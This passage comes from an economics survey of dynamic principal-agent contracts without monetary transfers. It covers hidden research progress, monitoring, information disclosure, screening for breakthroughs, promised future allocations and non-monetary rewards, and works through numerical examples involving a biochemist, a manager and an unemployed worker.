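Before a report, he finds a compound at rate 1 and loses his funding at rate 1/6, so he finds one in time with probability 6/7. A compound is worth $350,000 to him, so U is $300,000. Finding one therefore raises his value by exactly the $50,000 needed to make him search. The funding-loss rate of 1/6 also fits Green and Taylor's formula for probation, σ = φ/U, although here probation begins on the first day.

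He has no reason to lie, because a false report is worth less than the $300,000 he expects from honest work. He also has no reason to hide a compound. Hiding it would let him divert $50,000 a year, but the risk of termination would cost him $350,000/6, or about $58,000 a year.

Without reports, the director would have to use one termination rate for both stages. Let q be the chance that a working agent has his next breakthrough before she stops him. A compound is then worth Sq to him, and the whole project Sq², so he searches if

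λSq(1 − q) ≥ φ

The largest q that satisfies this is 85.4%, so the chance of finishing is q², or about 73%. The single rate has to be high enough to make the agent search, which is higher than the mouse trial requires. With reports, the director can drop the random threat once the agent has a compound.

| Arrangement | Chance of completion | Director's value |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and progress both observed | 100% | $800,000 |
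| Progress observed, a deadline for each stage | 75% | $589,000 |
| The same deadlines with progress hidden | 84% | $547,000 |
| Best single deadline (3.25 years), no reports | 79% | $570,000 |
| One termination rate, no reports | 73% | $570,000 |
| Random termination with reports | 75% | $589,000 |
| Eight guaranteed months, then random termination with reports | 81% | $619,000 |

The last row exceeds 75% because the agent does not always work while he has funding. If he finds a compound four months into the guaranteed period, he diverts money for the remaining four months and then reports the compound. The director allows this because it rewards him for the compound, and free use of the grant is the only reward she can give. The guarantee wastes about $18,000 on average, but the director gains more than that because some searches she would have stopped in the first eight months now continue.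 There may be better ways to tolerate some diversion.

### When the stake is too small

With a stake of $120,000, the limit for two stages is 17%, and the director could reach that limit if she could see the compound. She would allow ten and a half months for the mouse trial, and the whole project would be worth $20,000 to the agent at the start. But if she relies on his reports, he can claim on the first day that he has a compound and divert $44,000 over those ten and a half months.

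Changing the deadlines or the termination rate does not help. Whatever an agent with a compound plans to report, an agent without one can report too, and divert money for as long as the funding lasts. So a compound can never raise the agent's value by more than

S − φ/λ − (φ/λ) ln(λS/φ)

The most a compound can be worth to the agent is the largest possible gap between what he can earn with it in a given time and what he could divert in that time. With a stake of $120,000, that is about $26,000. He searches only if a compound is worth at least $50,000 to him, so no funding rule can make him search.

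The gap reaches $50,000 when the stake is about $157,000. At that stake, the full limit is already 36%, and random termination with reports reaches the full limit from there on. A small difference in the stake can therefore determine whether the project is possible. When the stake is large, the director loses little by not seeing progress, as was the case when she could pay the agent.

### Fixed wages and monitoring

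The director in the example learns about effort only from completion. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, the principal buys signals about whether the agent is working. She pays him a fixed wage and cannot see his effort or the revenue it brings. She chooses how often a signal arrives and how reliable it is, and more reliable signals cost more. The 2022 version of the paper describes the contract as one with no transfer and gives the example of a medical board that wants a physician to provide good care.

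The best contract, if the agent must work for as long as he has the job, uses one kind of signal. It is a piece of bad news that arrives at random and leads to immediate dismissal. Let m be the rate at which it arrives when the agent works, and suppose it arrives L times as often when he shirks. If the job is worth W to him and shirking saves him k a year, he works if

m(L − 1)W ≥ k

This resembles Biais and coauthors' condition for a careful manager, except that the penalty is always the loss of the whole job.

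Suppose shirking is worth $10,000 a year to the agent, the job is worth $100,000 more to him than his alternatives, and he loses the job whenever bad news arrives. If bad news is only twice as likely when he shirks, deterring him requires that it arrive at a rate of 10% a year even when he works. If it is five times as likely, a rate of 2.5% is enough. If the job is also worth $200,000 more than his alternatives, the rate can fall to 1.25%. The principal can therefore motivate him with better evidence or a more valuable job.

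The principal relies on fewer but more reliable signals as time passes. Early on, she acts on frequent and rather unreliable bad news. An agent who survives this period faces a falling risk of dismissal, so his job becomes worth more to him. Dismissing him by mistake then does more harm, which justifies paying for more reliable signals. She also needs fewer of them because he has more to lose. The risk falls so fast that some agents keep their jobs, and keep working, forever.

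The terms of this contract depend only on how long the agent has been employed, with no warnings or bad records. This is because the principal does better to wait and buy one signal strong enough to justify dismissal than to collect several weaker ones. In Sannikov's model the principal cannot choose her signals, so she has to let small surprises accumulate in W.

Sannikov's principal comes close to the first best as both parties become very patient. When the principal instead buys her own signals, making both parties twice as patient benefits neither and only halves the speed at which monitoring changes.

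*Dynamic Monitoring Design* cites a 1981 study by Mincer and Jovanovic, who found that the length of employment explained half of the variation in job terminations and that the risk of termination fell with time in the job. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the pattern may instead arise as workers and firms learn whether they suit each other, an explanation that economists had already proposed.

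If the principal may let the agent shirk, she can reward him without spending money by giving him tenure, which in this model means keeping his job for life without working. The best contract then starts with a trial period in which the signals again become rarer and more reliable. Depending on the case, the principal dismisses the agent after bad news, gives him tenure after good news, or uses both rules. In some versions the trial ends at a fixed time, when she either dismisses him or gives him tenure. Like the biochemist's eight guaranteed months, tenure rewards success with freedom from work.

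In the paper, Wong stresses that the bad news is inconclusive. Agents always work under the main contract, so every agent dismissed under it is innocent, and the principal must still be willing to dismiss them. When monitoring is expensive, she must also keep long-serving agents whom she would rather dismiss, even without bad news, because they have become so costly to monitor.

Monitoring changes the effect of a salary. Suppose the foundation can audit the biochemist's accounts and ends the grant when an audit looks bad. His condition for working on a one-stage project becomes

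λ(S − U) + m(L − 1)U ≥ φ

A higher salary raises U, which makes the agent more reluctant to finish but also gives him more to lose from a bad audit. Raising the salary helps if m(L − 1) is greater than λ, that is, if diversion increases the risk of a bad audit by more than work increases the rate of success. In that case, audits could get even an agent without a stake to work. In Wong's model, success never ends the job, so a higher wage always strengthens the threat of dismissal.

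The model has no hidden progress. The agent's past work leaves nothing behind that only he can see, and he makes no reports.

### Telling the agent what success is worth

The director might instead influence what the biochemist believes about his stake. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, studies a laboratory head who cannot change a postdoctoral researcher's pay but knows better than he does how much a successful project would help his career. She commits to a rule for what she will tell him and when. Working takes effort, and he can stop at any time but cannot then resume. Both see when the task is complete, so only she has private information.

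In the simplest rule, the principal sends a single message at the start. If the reward is high, she always encourages the agent. If it is low, she encourages him only some of the time, as often as she can while keeping an encouraged agent willing to work.

The same idea can help the biochemist with the small stake. Suppose finishing is worth $400,000 to him if a drug company wants to hire him afterwards and nothing otherwise. Only the director knows the company's plans. He puts the chance of a job at 30%, so his expected stake is $120,000, too little to make him search. If the director always told him the truth, he would work in 30% of cases and finish in 75% of those, or 22.5% overall.

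She could also encourage him in three out of seven cases where there is no job. An encouraging message would then mean a 50% chance of a job, which makes his expected stake $200,000 and the limit for two stages 50%. She would send the message 60% of the time, so the project would succeed in 30% of all cases. She must stick to this rule, because if she always encouraged him, he would learn nothing from the message and would not search.

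Liu mainly asks when the principal gains by spreading her disclosures over time. Suppose a project takes a year of work on average, working costs the postdoc $50,000 a year, and success is worth either $100,000 or $20,000 to him. He thinks there is a 25% chance that it is worth $100,000, and he discounts the future at 5% a year. Without information he would not start, because he works only if he puts that chance at 37.5% or more.

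With a single message, the principal can get the agent to work on the low-reward project five times out of nine, and he then works until it is complete. Or she can say nothing for about nine months and then tell him the truth. He is only just willing to work during that time, because he can stop if the news is bad and continue if it is good.

Both rules leave the postdoc with an expected gain of zero. Under the delayed rule, he always works early on but always stops later if the reward is low. Liu proves that when the reward does not affect how fast the project succeeds, delay is better for the principal only if she is less patient than the agent. Otherwise, no rule is better for her than a single message at the start. The head of a laboratory might be less patient, for example, if she has just hired the postdoc and will soon come up for promotion.

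The result changes if high-reward projects also tend to succeed sooner. A postdoc who has worked for a year without success suspects that the reward is low, and he eventually stops even if he began with some confidence. The principal always gains from disclosing information over time, however patient she is.

If the principal is at least as patient as the agent, the best rule has her announce bad news at random times. Suppose high-reward projects succeed at a rate of 1 per year and low-reward ones at a rate of 0.5. If she announces a low reward at a rate of 0.5 per year, the chance that he sees neither a success nor an announcement in a short interval dt is 1 − dt for both kinds of project. He therefore learns nothing from silence and keeps working. If he is too pessimistic at first, she also sends an encouraging message at the start.

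An agent who could resume work after a break, or who alone knew his progress, would have options that Liu's postdoc lacks. Liu shows that information about the reward remains useful when the principal can pay a wage, as long as the contract cannot depend on the agent's effort or on completion of the task.

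## Curello and Sinander: getting a breakthrough disclosed without money

The two-stage example combined hidden effort with hidden progress. *Screening for breakthroughs*, by Gregorio Curello and Ludvig Sinander, studies hidden progress alone. A better technology arrives at a random date, and only the agent sees it. He can prove he has it at any time after that, but the principal will then want to use it in a way that leaves him worse off. She controls his utility over time through her decisions, and she can commit fully to a contract. The breakthrough requires no effort from him, so he chooses only when to disclose it.

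Curello and Sinander leave out effort, so a report serves a different purpose in their model. In Green and Taylor's model, the director asks about the compound only because the biochemist might be shirking. Curello and Sinander's principal wants the breakthrough itself, which she cannot use until the agent discloses it.

### Two frontiers and a conflict

One of Curello and Sinander's examples is a manager who hides a subordinate's new skill. Suppose an engineer produces $100,000 a year on the manager's team. At some point the engineer becomes able to run a new division and would produce $250,000 a year there. Before then, the engineer would produce nothing outside the team. The chief executive cares only about output, but the manager enjoys having a larger team, so keeping the engineer is worth $20,000 a year to him.

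Let u be the manager's utility, measured by the share of the engineer's time that his team gets. A frontier gives the most that the principal can earn while providing the agent with u. Before the breakthrough it is F0, and afterwards it is F1:

F0(u) = 100,000u

F1(u) = 250,000 − 150,000u

F0 peaks at the level u0, which is what the principal would give the agent before the breakthrough if she considered only her own interest. F1 peaks at the level u1. In the example, u0 is 1 because she wants the engineer on the team, and u1 is 0 because she later wants the engineer in the new division.

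The principal's and agent's interests conflict because u1 is below u0. Without this conflict, the agent would disclose at once even if the principal always did what suited her best, and she would reach the first best. The conflict would also disappear if the agent could pay the principal without limit, because both frontiers would then peak at zero. The model therefore requires some limit on the agent's liability before he discloses.

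The level u\* is the highest utility up to u0 at which the two frontiers have the same slope, or zero if there is none. In the example, F0 always rises and F1 always falls, so u\* is zero.

### Disclosing now, later or never

A contract specifies the agent's utility x before he discloses the breakthrough and the value X of what he gets from disclosure onward. Both can change over time. Curello and Sinander consider only undominated contracts. A contract is undominated if no other contract is at least as good for the principal under every probability distribution of the breakthrough's date and better under some distribution.

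Their first theorem is that an undominated contract always leaves the agent indifferent between disclosing now, disclosing later and never disclosing. With a discount rate of r, his reward for disclosing at time t is therefore

X(t) = r ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−r(s−t)) x(s) ds

which is what he would get by staying silent for ever.

It may seem obvious that the principal should cut any reward that is larger than necessary. But if the reward is already below u1, cutting it hurts her as well as the agent. The proof has to deal with this case. Divide time into periods, with a discount factor of β, and suppose the agent strictly prefers disclosing now to waiting one period:

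X(t) > (1 − β) x(t) + β X(t+1)

If x(t) and X(t+1) are both at least u1, then X(t) must be above u1, and the principal gains by lowering it. Otherwise, she gains by raising one that is below u1. If the agent strictly prefers to disclose, a small enough change leaves him willing to do so, so the principal can always improve on such a contract.

The path of x therefore describes the whole contract. It also follows that the agent expects the same total utility whether the breakthrough comes early, late or never. Curello and Sinander say that their results still hold when the breakthrough's date depends on the agent's hidden, costly effort, an extension they leave to a working paper. But if a breakthrough leaves him no better off, he has no reason to exert that effort.

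### Why the best contract has a deadline

Suppose that F0 is a straight line up to u0, as in the example. This happens whenever the principal has only two options before the breakthrough and can divide the time between them. If the breakthrough arrives at date τ, her expected payoff is

F0(X(0)) + E[ e^(−rτ) (F1 − F0)(X(τ)) ]

The first term is what she would get if the breakthrough never came, and the second is what she gains from its disclosure.

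The principal can take any contract that keeps the agent's utility between u\* and u0 and bring that utility forward without changing its total value, by giving him u0 until some date T and u\* afterwards. The first term stays the same. At every date after the start, the agent has less utility still to come, so his reward for disclosing falls towards u\*, where the gap between the frontiers is widest. The second term therefore rises, whatever the date of the breakthrough.

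This is the reasoning behind the second theorem, which says that when F0 is straight, every undominated contract gives the agent u0 until a deadline T and u\* after it. The reward for disclosure is

X(t) = u0 (1 − e^(−r(T−t))) + u\* e^(−r(T−t))

before the deadline, and u\* after it.

The principal uses her beliefs about when the breakthrough will come only to choose the deadline, T. If the breakthrough comes late, a late deadline helps her because she can keep using the old technology efficiently. If it comes early, a late deadline means she must give the agent a larger reward. The best deadline is therefore later when breakthroughs tend to come later.

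### The reward for giving up the engineer

Suppose the engineer takes four years on average to acquire the skill (λ = 0.25), and everyone discounts the future at 10% a year. The chief executive leaves the engineer on the team until the deadline. If the manager has disclosed nothing by then, the chief executive takes the engineer away for good unless the manager later proves that the engineer has the skill.

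At the deadline, keeping the engineer on the team yields $100,000 a year. Moving the engineer yields $250,000 if the skill is there and nothing if it isn't. She should therefore set the deadline where the chance that the engineer has the skill reaches 40%:

T = (1/λ) ln(1/0.6)

which is about two years.

| When the manager discloses | Reward he needs | Equivalent share of the engineer's time, for ever |
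|---|---|---|
| At the start | $37,000 | 18% |
| After one year | $20,000 | 10% |
| After 18 months | $11,000 | 5% |
| After the deadline | nothing | none |

A manager who discovers the skill after a year could keep quiet and keep the engineer for roughly another year, which is worth $20,000 to him. To get him to disclose it, the chief executive has to offer him something worth as much. After the deadline, the manager has already lost the engineer, so he gains nothing by keeping quiet.

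The contract is worth an average of $187,000 a year to her, compared with $207,000 in the first best. But prompt disclosure gains her nothing in this case, and she would do just as well to ask about the skill on the last day. She can reward the manager by leaving the engineer on his team until the deadline, which costs her exactly as much as lending the team a share of the engineer's time forever.

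Early disclosure becomes valuable when she has a cheaper way to reward the manager. Suppose the engineer can run the new division while advising the old team, which gives the manager half his usual benefit and reduces output only to $230,000, or suppose she can pay the manager a bonus.

| Cheapest reward available | Cost of giving the manager $1 of benefit | Best deadline | Reward at the start | Chief executive's average value per year |
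|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's time | $7.50 | 2.0 years | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| Advice to the old team | $2 | 5.0 years | $79,000 | $196,000 |
| A bonus | $1 | 7.2 years | $102,000 | $200,000 |

The less the principal gives up to reward disclosure, the longer she can leave the engineer on the team. A 2021 draft of *Screening for breakthroughs* shows that undominated contracts never pay the agent before he discloses. They pay him afterwards only if rewarding him through decisions would cost the principal more than a dollar for each dollar of benefit to him.

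All three versions depend on the principal's commitment. If the manager discloses nothing because the engineer has no new skill, the principal must still take a productive engineer off the team. She and the manager would then both prefer to undo the move, so the contract is not renegotiation-proof.

### When the decline is gradual

If F0 is curved, the principal does better with intermediate levels of utility than by alternating between extremes. The third theorem covers this case, provided that the breakthrough is not available at the start and could arrive arbitrarily late. While the agent discloses nothing, his utility still starts at u0 and falls towards u\*, but it may fall gradually. Where it is below u0 and the frontiers are smooth, it changes at the rate

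dx/dt = −h(t) (F0′(x) − F1′(X)) / (−F0″(x))

where h(t) is the chance per unit of time that a breakthrough arrives, if none has come yet. The agent's utility falls faster when a breakthrough is more likely and more slowly where F0 is more curved.

Curello and Sinander solve a case with quadratic frontiers. For example, let

F0(u) = (100 − u/2) u

F1(u) = 4 (40 − u/2) u + 9,000

so that u0 is 100, u1 is 40 and u\* is 20. If λ and r are both 10% a year, the best contract is

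x(t) = 20 + 80e^(−0.1t) and X(t) = 20 + 40e^(−0.1t)

An agent who discloses near the start gets 60 a year, more than the 40 that the principal would choose for herself. The reward for disclosing drops below 40 after about seven years. From then on, once the agent has disclosed, a higher reward would make both of them better off. The principal has to refuse it, because a higher reward for late disclosure would encourage agents with early breakthroughs to wait.

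The long-run level is u\* because two opposing effects balance there. Suppose no breakthrough has come for many years and the agent's utility has settled at some level. The principal could bring a little of the agent's future utility forward. She gains if the breakthrough comes late, because she has used the old technology more efficiently in the meantime, and this gain is proportional to the slope of F0. But the reward for late disclosure falls further below u1, and her loss from this is proportional to the slope of F1. The two effects balance only where the slopes are equal.

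### Unemployment benefits

Curello and Sinander apply the model to unemployment insurance. A worker receives a job offer at a random date and can delay starting the job. The state sees when he starts but not when he received the offer. Curello and Sinander cite evidence that such delays are common.

The worker's utility u depends on his consumption C and his labour L. The state values his welfare and its own revenue:

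v = u + m(wL − C)

where w is the wage and m is the value to society of a dollar of public money. If the state could see offers, it would give everyone the same consumption and ask those with offers to work. An offer would then make a worker worse off, and this is the conflict of interest. In this application u\* is zero, so the best benefits start at the socially optimal level and fall towards the lowest acceptable standard of living.

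Many countries reduce benefits abruptly at a deadline. According to the 2021 draft, Germany in January 2021 paid 60% of a worker's previous net salary until the deadline and €446 a month afterwards. In the model, a deadline is close to optimal if F0 is nearly straight, which is true if an extra euro is worth about the same to a poor worker as to a richer one, or if public revenue matters little compared with the worker's welfare. If F0 is never more than a given amount above the straight line between its values at u\* and u0, the state loses at most that amount by using the best deadline. Where neither condition comes close to holding, gradual cuts are better in the model. Italy's system was of this kind, reducing benefits by 3% a month from the fourth month.

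The model also implies later deadlines for workers with poor job prospects. Germany and France give workers older than about 50 more time, and both extended deadlines during the 2020 recession. This only weakly supports the theory, because a government acting only out of sympathy for people who struggle to find work would do the same.

The application leaves out savings and differences in wages, and it assumes that job offers do not expire. Its optimal scheme combines a benefit deadline with taxes that depend on how long a worker was unemployed, because a worker who starts a job early must get a better deal for the rest of his working life than one who starts late.

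### When an unproven claim is enough

The agent in this model can hide a breakthrough but cannot invent one. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a wider class of problems with this feature, in which only the agent knows which options are feasible. They show that their framework includes a static version of Curello and Sinander's model, where the agent knows from the start when the breakthrough will arrive. An agent whose breakthrough arrives earlier has more options to offer, but the principal promises the same utility whatever the date. The deadlines are the same as in the original model, so they do not depend on the agent learning about the breakthrough only when it happens.

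The agent often doesn't need to prove a breakthrough. Curello and Sinander point out that unverifiable reports work just as well as proof if the principal sees her own payoff as it arrives, because she can test a claim by briefly using the new technology. For example, the chief executive can put the engineer in charge of the new division for a few weeks. If the manager lied, the division will produce nothing.

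Even without a test, the manager would not gain by lying. He gets the same reward for disclosing the skill as for saying nothing, so if he made a false claim after one year, he would get the same $20,000 as if he had stayed silent. With the test, the chief executive can punish a false claim, so the manager strictly prefers not to make one.

Neither argument works in the biochemist's case. The director's payoff doesn't change until the drug candidate is complete, so she cannot use it to test his claim that he has a compound. She also rewards that claim with more time, which is worth a different amount to a biochemist who has a compound than to one who wants to divert the money.

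### An expert who hides that the project is over

Sometimes the agent privately knows that the project should stop. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm that manages a project of uncertain scope with advice from an expert, who knows when the project has run its course but wants to prolong his employment. Madsen's *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* has a similar setting, in which profits fluctuate and the project eventually becomes unprofitable.

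If the firm can neither pay the expert for his advice nor observe any outside sign of the project's state, it learns nothing from him, because he wants to stay as long as possible whatever he knows. The director likewise learned nothing from a biochemist with no stake in the project.

Payments help the firm. For example, suppose there is no discounting, the job is worth $10,000 a month more to the expert than his alternatives, and the firm sets a deadline of 12 months. If the project is no longer worth continuing after four months, he needs $80,000 to say so, because he gives up eight months of employment. After 11 months he needs only $10,000, because he gives up one month. Madsen's optimal contract also combines a deadline with payments that decline as it approaches.

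In the illustration, the payments make the expert willing to be honest, but he would be equally willing to declare a healthy project finished. Curello and Sinander argue that the firm in Madsen's model needs an outside signal, even a noisy one, to learn anything useful from the expert, because his preferences do not depend on when the project expires.

The project's own output can provide such a signal. Madsen finds that when the firm learns from output, the deadline is hard at first and softens as performance declines. A soft deadline in his model is an end date that depends on output, so results affect the end date more once the project has begun to do badly. Under the soft deadline in Green and Taylor's contract, the principal instead ends the project at random.

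## Guo and Hörner: promises of future decisions in place of money

In Curello and Sinander's model, the agent discloses a single breakthrough. Many agents have to report repeatedly and want the principal's help whatever the truth is. Guo and Hörner's *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), revised as *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (2020), asks how a principal can get honest reports from such an agent when she can motivate him only through her later decisions.

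Suppose the foundation owns a microscope that costs $2,250 a month to run. Using it for a month is worth $3,000 to the biochemist if his samples are ready and $1,000 if they are not. Only he knows whether they are ready, and the director never finds out. She cares about his benefit as well as the cost, so she wants him to have the microscope only when his samples are ready, but he would like it every month.

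In general, the value is h or l and the cost is c, with l < c < h. The values follow a two-state Markov chain, so the chance of a high value next month depends only on this month's value. The director can commit fully to a rule, but she can neither pay nor charge the biochemist. An unused month cannot be saved for later. The model has no hidden effort, because nothing the biochemist does affects when his samples are ready.

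### Paying for today's month with later ones

If the director could charge $2,250 a month for the microscope, the biochemist would ask for it only when he needed it. Without money, she can discourage needless requests only by making each request reduce his future use.

Guo and Hörner begin with a two-month case without discounting. The first month's value is equally likely to be high or low, and the second month's value is the same as the first's with probability κ. If there were only one month, the director would refuse to lend the microscope, because its average value of $2,000 is below the cost.

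With two months, she can give the biochemist a quota of one, to use when he likes. If the first month's value is high, he uses it at once. If it is low, he waits, because the second month can't be worth less. But when κ is 80%, a biochemist whose first month has a low value expects the second to be worth only $1,400, so the director loses $850 on average whenever he waits. Overall, the quota loses her $50 on average, so she would do better to offer nothing.

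The quota gives the biochemist more than he needs to be honest. He gains $1,000 by taking the first month when its value is low, so a 71% chance of a month worth $1,400 is enough to make him wait. This change gains the director $71 on average. It also raises the limit on κ below which the rule is worth offering from 75% to 86%.

### Independent values and a single promise

Now suppose the months go on for ever and each value is independent of the last, with a probability q of being high. Both parties discount next month by a factor δ. The director can then summarise the past in one number, the biochemist's continuation value B, measured before he learns this month's value. Let p_h and p_l be the chances that he gets the microscope after reporting a high or a low value, and B_h and B_l his continuation values from next month on. In total dollars, the director's value W satisfies

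W(B) = max { q p_h (h − c) + (1 − q) p_l (l − c) + δ [q W(B_h) + (1 − q) W(B_l)] }

She has to keep her promise,

B = q (p_h h + δB_h) + (1 − q) (p_l l + δB_l)

and a biochemist with a low value must be willing to admit it:

p_l l + δB_l ≥ p_h l + δB_h

A biochemist with a high value must also be willing to report it, but this turns out not to restrict her.

Two observations solve the problem. First, the director should lend the microscope in high months and withhold it in low ones for as long as her promise allows, because each dollar of benefit she provides yields 25 cents after costs in a high month and loses $1.25 in a low one. Second, she should make a biochemist with a low value only just willing to admit it. W is concave, so making the gap between B_h and B_l wider than is needed for honest reporting would lower her average value.

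With p_h = 1 and p_l = 0, the second observation gives δB_l = l + δB_h. Substituting this into the promise gives

B_h = (B − q(h − l) − l) / δ

B_l = (B − q(h − l)) / δ

These equations describe a budget. Each month the director deducts a fixed amount, q(h − l), deducts a further l if the biochemist takes the microscope, and adds interest to what is left. The microscope is worth exactly l to him in a low month, so he gains nothing by taking it then. The fixed deduction accounts for the extra benefit he gets, on average, from high months.

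*Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) applies the same kind of recursion to several agents competing for one resource. The planner must be able to keep her promises to all of them, whatever they report.

### Ten months of a budget

Let q be one half and δ be 0.9. The fee and the price are then $1,000 each. The director can promise at most the microscope every month forever, which is worth $20,000 to the biochemist. Solving her equation gives a best starting budget of about $13,900.

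The last column of the table shows how many months in a row the biochemist could take the microscope before the budget ran out.

| Month | Samples ready? | Microscope | Budget afterwards | Months he could claim in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $13,900 | 11.3 |
| 1 | No | Forgoes | $14,300 | 12.0 |
| 2 | Yes | Takes | $13,700 | 11.0 |
| 3 | No | Forgoes | $14,100 | 11.6 |
| 4 | Yes | Takes | $13,500 | 10.6 |
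| 5 | Yes | Takes | $12,700 | 9.6 |
| 6 | No | Forgoes | $13,000 | 10.0 |
| 7 | Yes | Takes | $12,300 | 9.0 |
| 8 | Yes | Takes | $11,400 | 8.0 |
| 9 | Yes | Takes | $10,500 | 7.0 |
| 10 | Yes | Takes | $9,400 | 6.0 |

After the tenth month, the biochemist's budget is below $10,000, and at that level the fee is larger than the interest. The budget now shrinks even when he goes without the microscope, so it will eventually run out. Once less than $2,000 remains, the director grants a request with a probability equal to the budget divided by $2,000, and after that she never lends him the microscope again.

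If his samples had never been ready, his budget would have grown to about $19,100 after eight months. Forgoing the microscope a ninth time would push it past $20,000, the most she can ever deliver. She therefore gives him the excess at once, as a 6% chance of having the microscope that month even though he does not need it. After that he has it every month for ever, which costs her $250 a month more than it is worth.

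### Ending with nothing or with everything

These are the only two possible endings, and one of them is certain to occur. Guo and Hörner derive the odds from the slope of W. The equations for B_h and B_l imply that the slope today equals the average of next month's possible slopes. The director starts at the peak of W, where the slope is zero, so the average slope at the end must also be zero. It is (h − c)/h if the biochemist ends with nothing and −(c − l)/l if he ends with everything. The chance of nothing, divided by the chance of everything, is therefore

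((c − l)/l) / ((h − c)/h)

With the microscope, the odds are 1.25/0.25, or 5 to 1, so he ends with nothing five times out of six. The odds don't depend on how often his samples are ready or on how patient the parties are, though more patience delays the ending. Under the contract, the director gets about 89% of the first best when δ is 0.9 and about 96% when δ is 0.99.

Efficiency therefore falls over time. At first the biochemist has the microscope exactly when he needs it, and later the director ignores his needs altogether. Guo and Hörner contrast this with a model by the economist Marco Battaglini, in which the values are the same but payments are allowed and the seller maximises revenue. In that model, the inefficiency comes early and then disappears. The parties can settle each promise at once with money, but promises of future use accumulate until the director can promise no more or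 has nothing left to take away.

If the director could pay the biochemist but not charge him, she might still choose not to pay. Guo and Hörner show that she never uses money if c − l is less than l, because lending the microscope in a low month then wastes less than she would have to pay him to forgo it. At a cost of $2,250, lending wastes $1,250 and paying him to forgo it takes $1,000, so some payments would help her. If the cost were below $2,000, she would pay nothing.

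The ending in which the biochemist gets nothing is vulnerable to renegotiation, since both parties would rather start again with a new budget. If the contract had to survive renegotiation, promises could not fall below some minimum and would rise again after reaching it, though the biochemist could still end with everything.

### Persistent values and two promises

Samples that are ready this month may well be ready next month too. Because the agent's private information lasts, a single promise is not enough, as in Green and Taylor's contract. The director has to promise two amounts for next month, one if the value is high that month and one if it is low. Two amounts are enough, even for an agent who has lied, because last month's value no longer matters once this month's is known.

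Under the best contract, the director can still track both promises with a single number. A biochemist with a low value for the microscope is always indifferent between telling the truth and claiming a high one, so each type's promised payoff equals what he would get by taking the microscope every month until his entitlement ran out. Guo and Hörner define this entitlement, z, as the number of months in a row he could take it.

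Taking the microscope lowers z by one. If he forgoes it, his entitlement becomes z′, chosen so that

l = δ E[ U(v′, z′) − U(v′, z − 1) | low value now ]

Here v′ is next month's value, and U(v′, z) is what z months in a row are worth to him at that point. The right side is the value of the months he earns by waiting.

The director adds these months at the end of the biochemist's entitlement. Suppose the value changes from one month to the next with probability 10%. If his value is low now, next month is worth $1,200 to him on average, while a month five months away is worth $1,670. Discounting aside, rewarding him with later months costs the director less because he is more likely to need the microscope then, which is also when she wants him to have it.

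### Why persistence hurts

In continuous time, z is the time for which the biochemist could keep the microscope without a break. It runs down like a clock while he uses it. While he forgoes it, it changes at the rate

dz/dt = l e^(rz) / m(z) − 1

where r is the discount rate and m(z) is what he expects the microscope to be worth to him z months from now, given a low value today:

m(z) = qh + (1 − q)l − q(h − l) e^(−(λ_h + λ_l)z)

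In this formula, λ_h and λ_l are the rates at which high and low values end. When values are more persistent, the biochemist thinks his needs are less likely to have changed by the end of his entitlement, so the director must add more time to make him wait.

Suppose z is five months and r is 10% a month. If values switch so often that today's value doesn't help predict future ones, the clock loses 0.18 months for each month of waiting. If values last ten months on average, the clock barely changes during waiting. If they last 50 months, it gains 0.40 months for each month of waiting. The clock then swings more widely as he alternates between waiting and using the microscope, so he sooner ends up either never using it again or always using it.

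Guo and Hörner prove that, in the continuous-time limit, greater persistence lowers the principal's payoff if both switching rates fall in proportion, whatever entitlement she starts with. As the values become permanent, she can do no better than always lend the microscope or never lend it. The agent may gain from greater persistence, because he always gets the microscope in this limit if its average value is above the cost. If the average value is below the cost, he never gets it.

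The harm comes from values that tend to stay the same, not from predictability itself. If high and low months strictly alternated, the director could let the biochemist choose either all the odd months or all the even ones. He would choose the months when he needed the microscope, and she would achieve the first best.

### Bird and Frug: rewards that arrive at random

Guo and Hörner's principal can supply the good in any period. In Bird and Frug's *Dynamic Non-monetary Incentives* (2019), the principal has to wait for a chance to reward the agent. Only the agent sees these chances arrive, and only he sees opportunities to do something that benefits her but leaves him worse off. She sees only the actions he takes.

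For example, the biochemist sometimes has a chance to help another laboratory that the foundation supports, and he can hide this chance from the director. Helping takes time that he values at $5,000. In return, the director can let him accept invitations to lecture abroad, although the trips disrupt the foundation's work. He cannot invent these invitations. Four arrive in an average year, and each is worth $2,500 to him.

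The best reward is permission to accept every invitation that arrives within a fixed period starting immediately, which Bird and Frug call a carte blanche. If invitations arrive at rate λ and each is worth g, permission for a period s is worth

u(s) = (λg/r)(1 − e^(−rs))

to the agent. Each time he helps, the principal extends the period just enough to raise u by what helping cost him.

With r at 10% a year, the biochemist earns about six months the first time he helps. If he helps again three months later, his remaining time rises from about three months to nine and a half. Extensions are longer the further in the future they fall. If the director already owes him $90,000, he has 23 years left, and helping once more adds seven. He cannot be owed more than $100,000, the value of accepting every invitation for ever.

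A fixed number of lectures would be a worse reward than a fixed period. Suppose the director allowed him two. If four invitations came in the next six months, he would have to decline two, and she would lose the chance to use them as rewards. If none came, she would still owe him both lectures when the next chance to help arose, so she could promise him less for helping then. A fixed period lets her use every invitation that comes while she owes him anything. What she owes him later then depends only on how often and when he has helped, not on his luck with invitations.

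In an earlier version, *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives*, Bird and Frug (2016) show that this contract also eventually reaches a final state, in which the agent is allowed to accept every invitation forever and the principal has nothing left to offer for his help. The agent is never permanently left without permission, because he can earn some by helping. The contract is also renegotiation-proof. The principal is better off the less she owes, so any change that benefits one of them harms the other.

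The principal is worse off when she cannot see the agent's opportunities to help. Seeing them would let her withdraw his permission to accept invitations if he refused. Bird and Frug construct a case in which she sees them and lets him enjoy every reward from the first occasion on, provided that he never refuses, and he helps every time. When he can conceal the opportunities, she cannot threaten to punish refusals this way. Not seeing the invitations does not hurt her, because her contract already lets him accept all of them while his permission lasts.

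When the principal has several kinds of reward, she starts with those that reduce her own payoff least per unit of benefit to the agent. She adds less efficient rewards before she has promised all of the most efficient ones, because delivering what she owes sooner leaves her more to offer later. When she owes a lot, she asks only for the most valuable kinds of help. If she needs none of these for a while, the amount she owes falls, and she may ask for a kind of help she recently let pass.

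### From private needs to private progress

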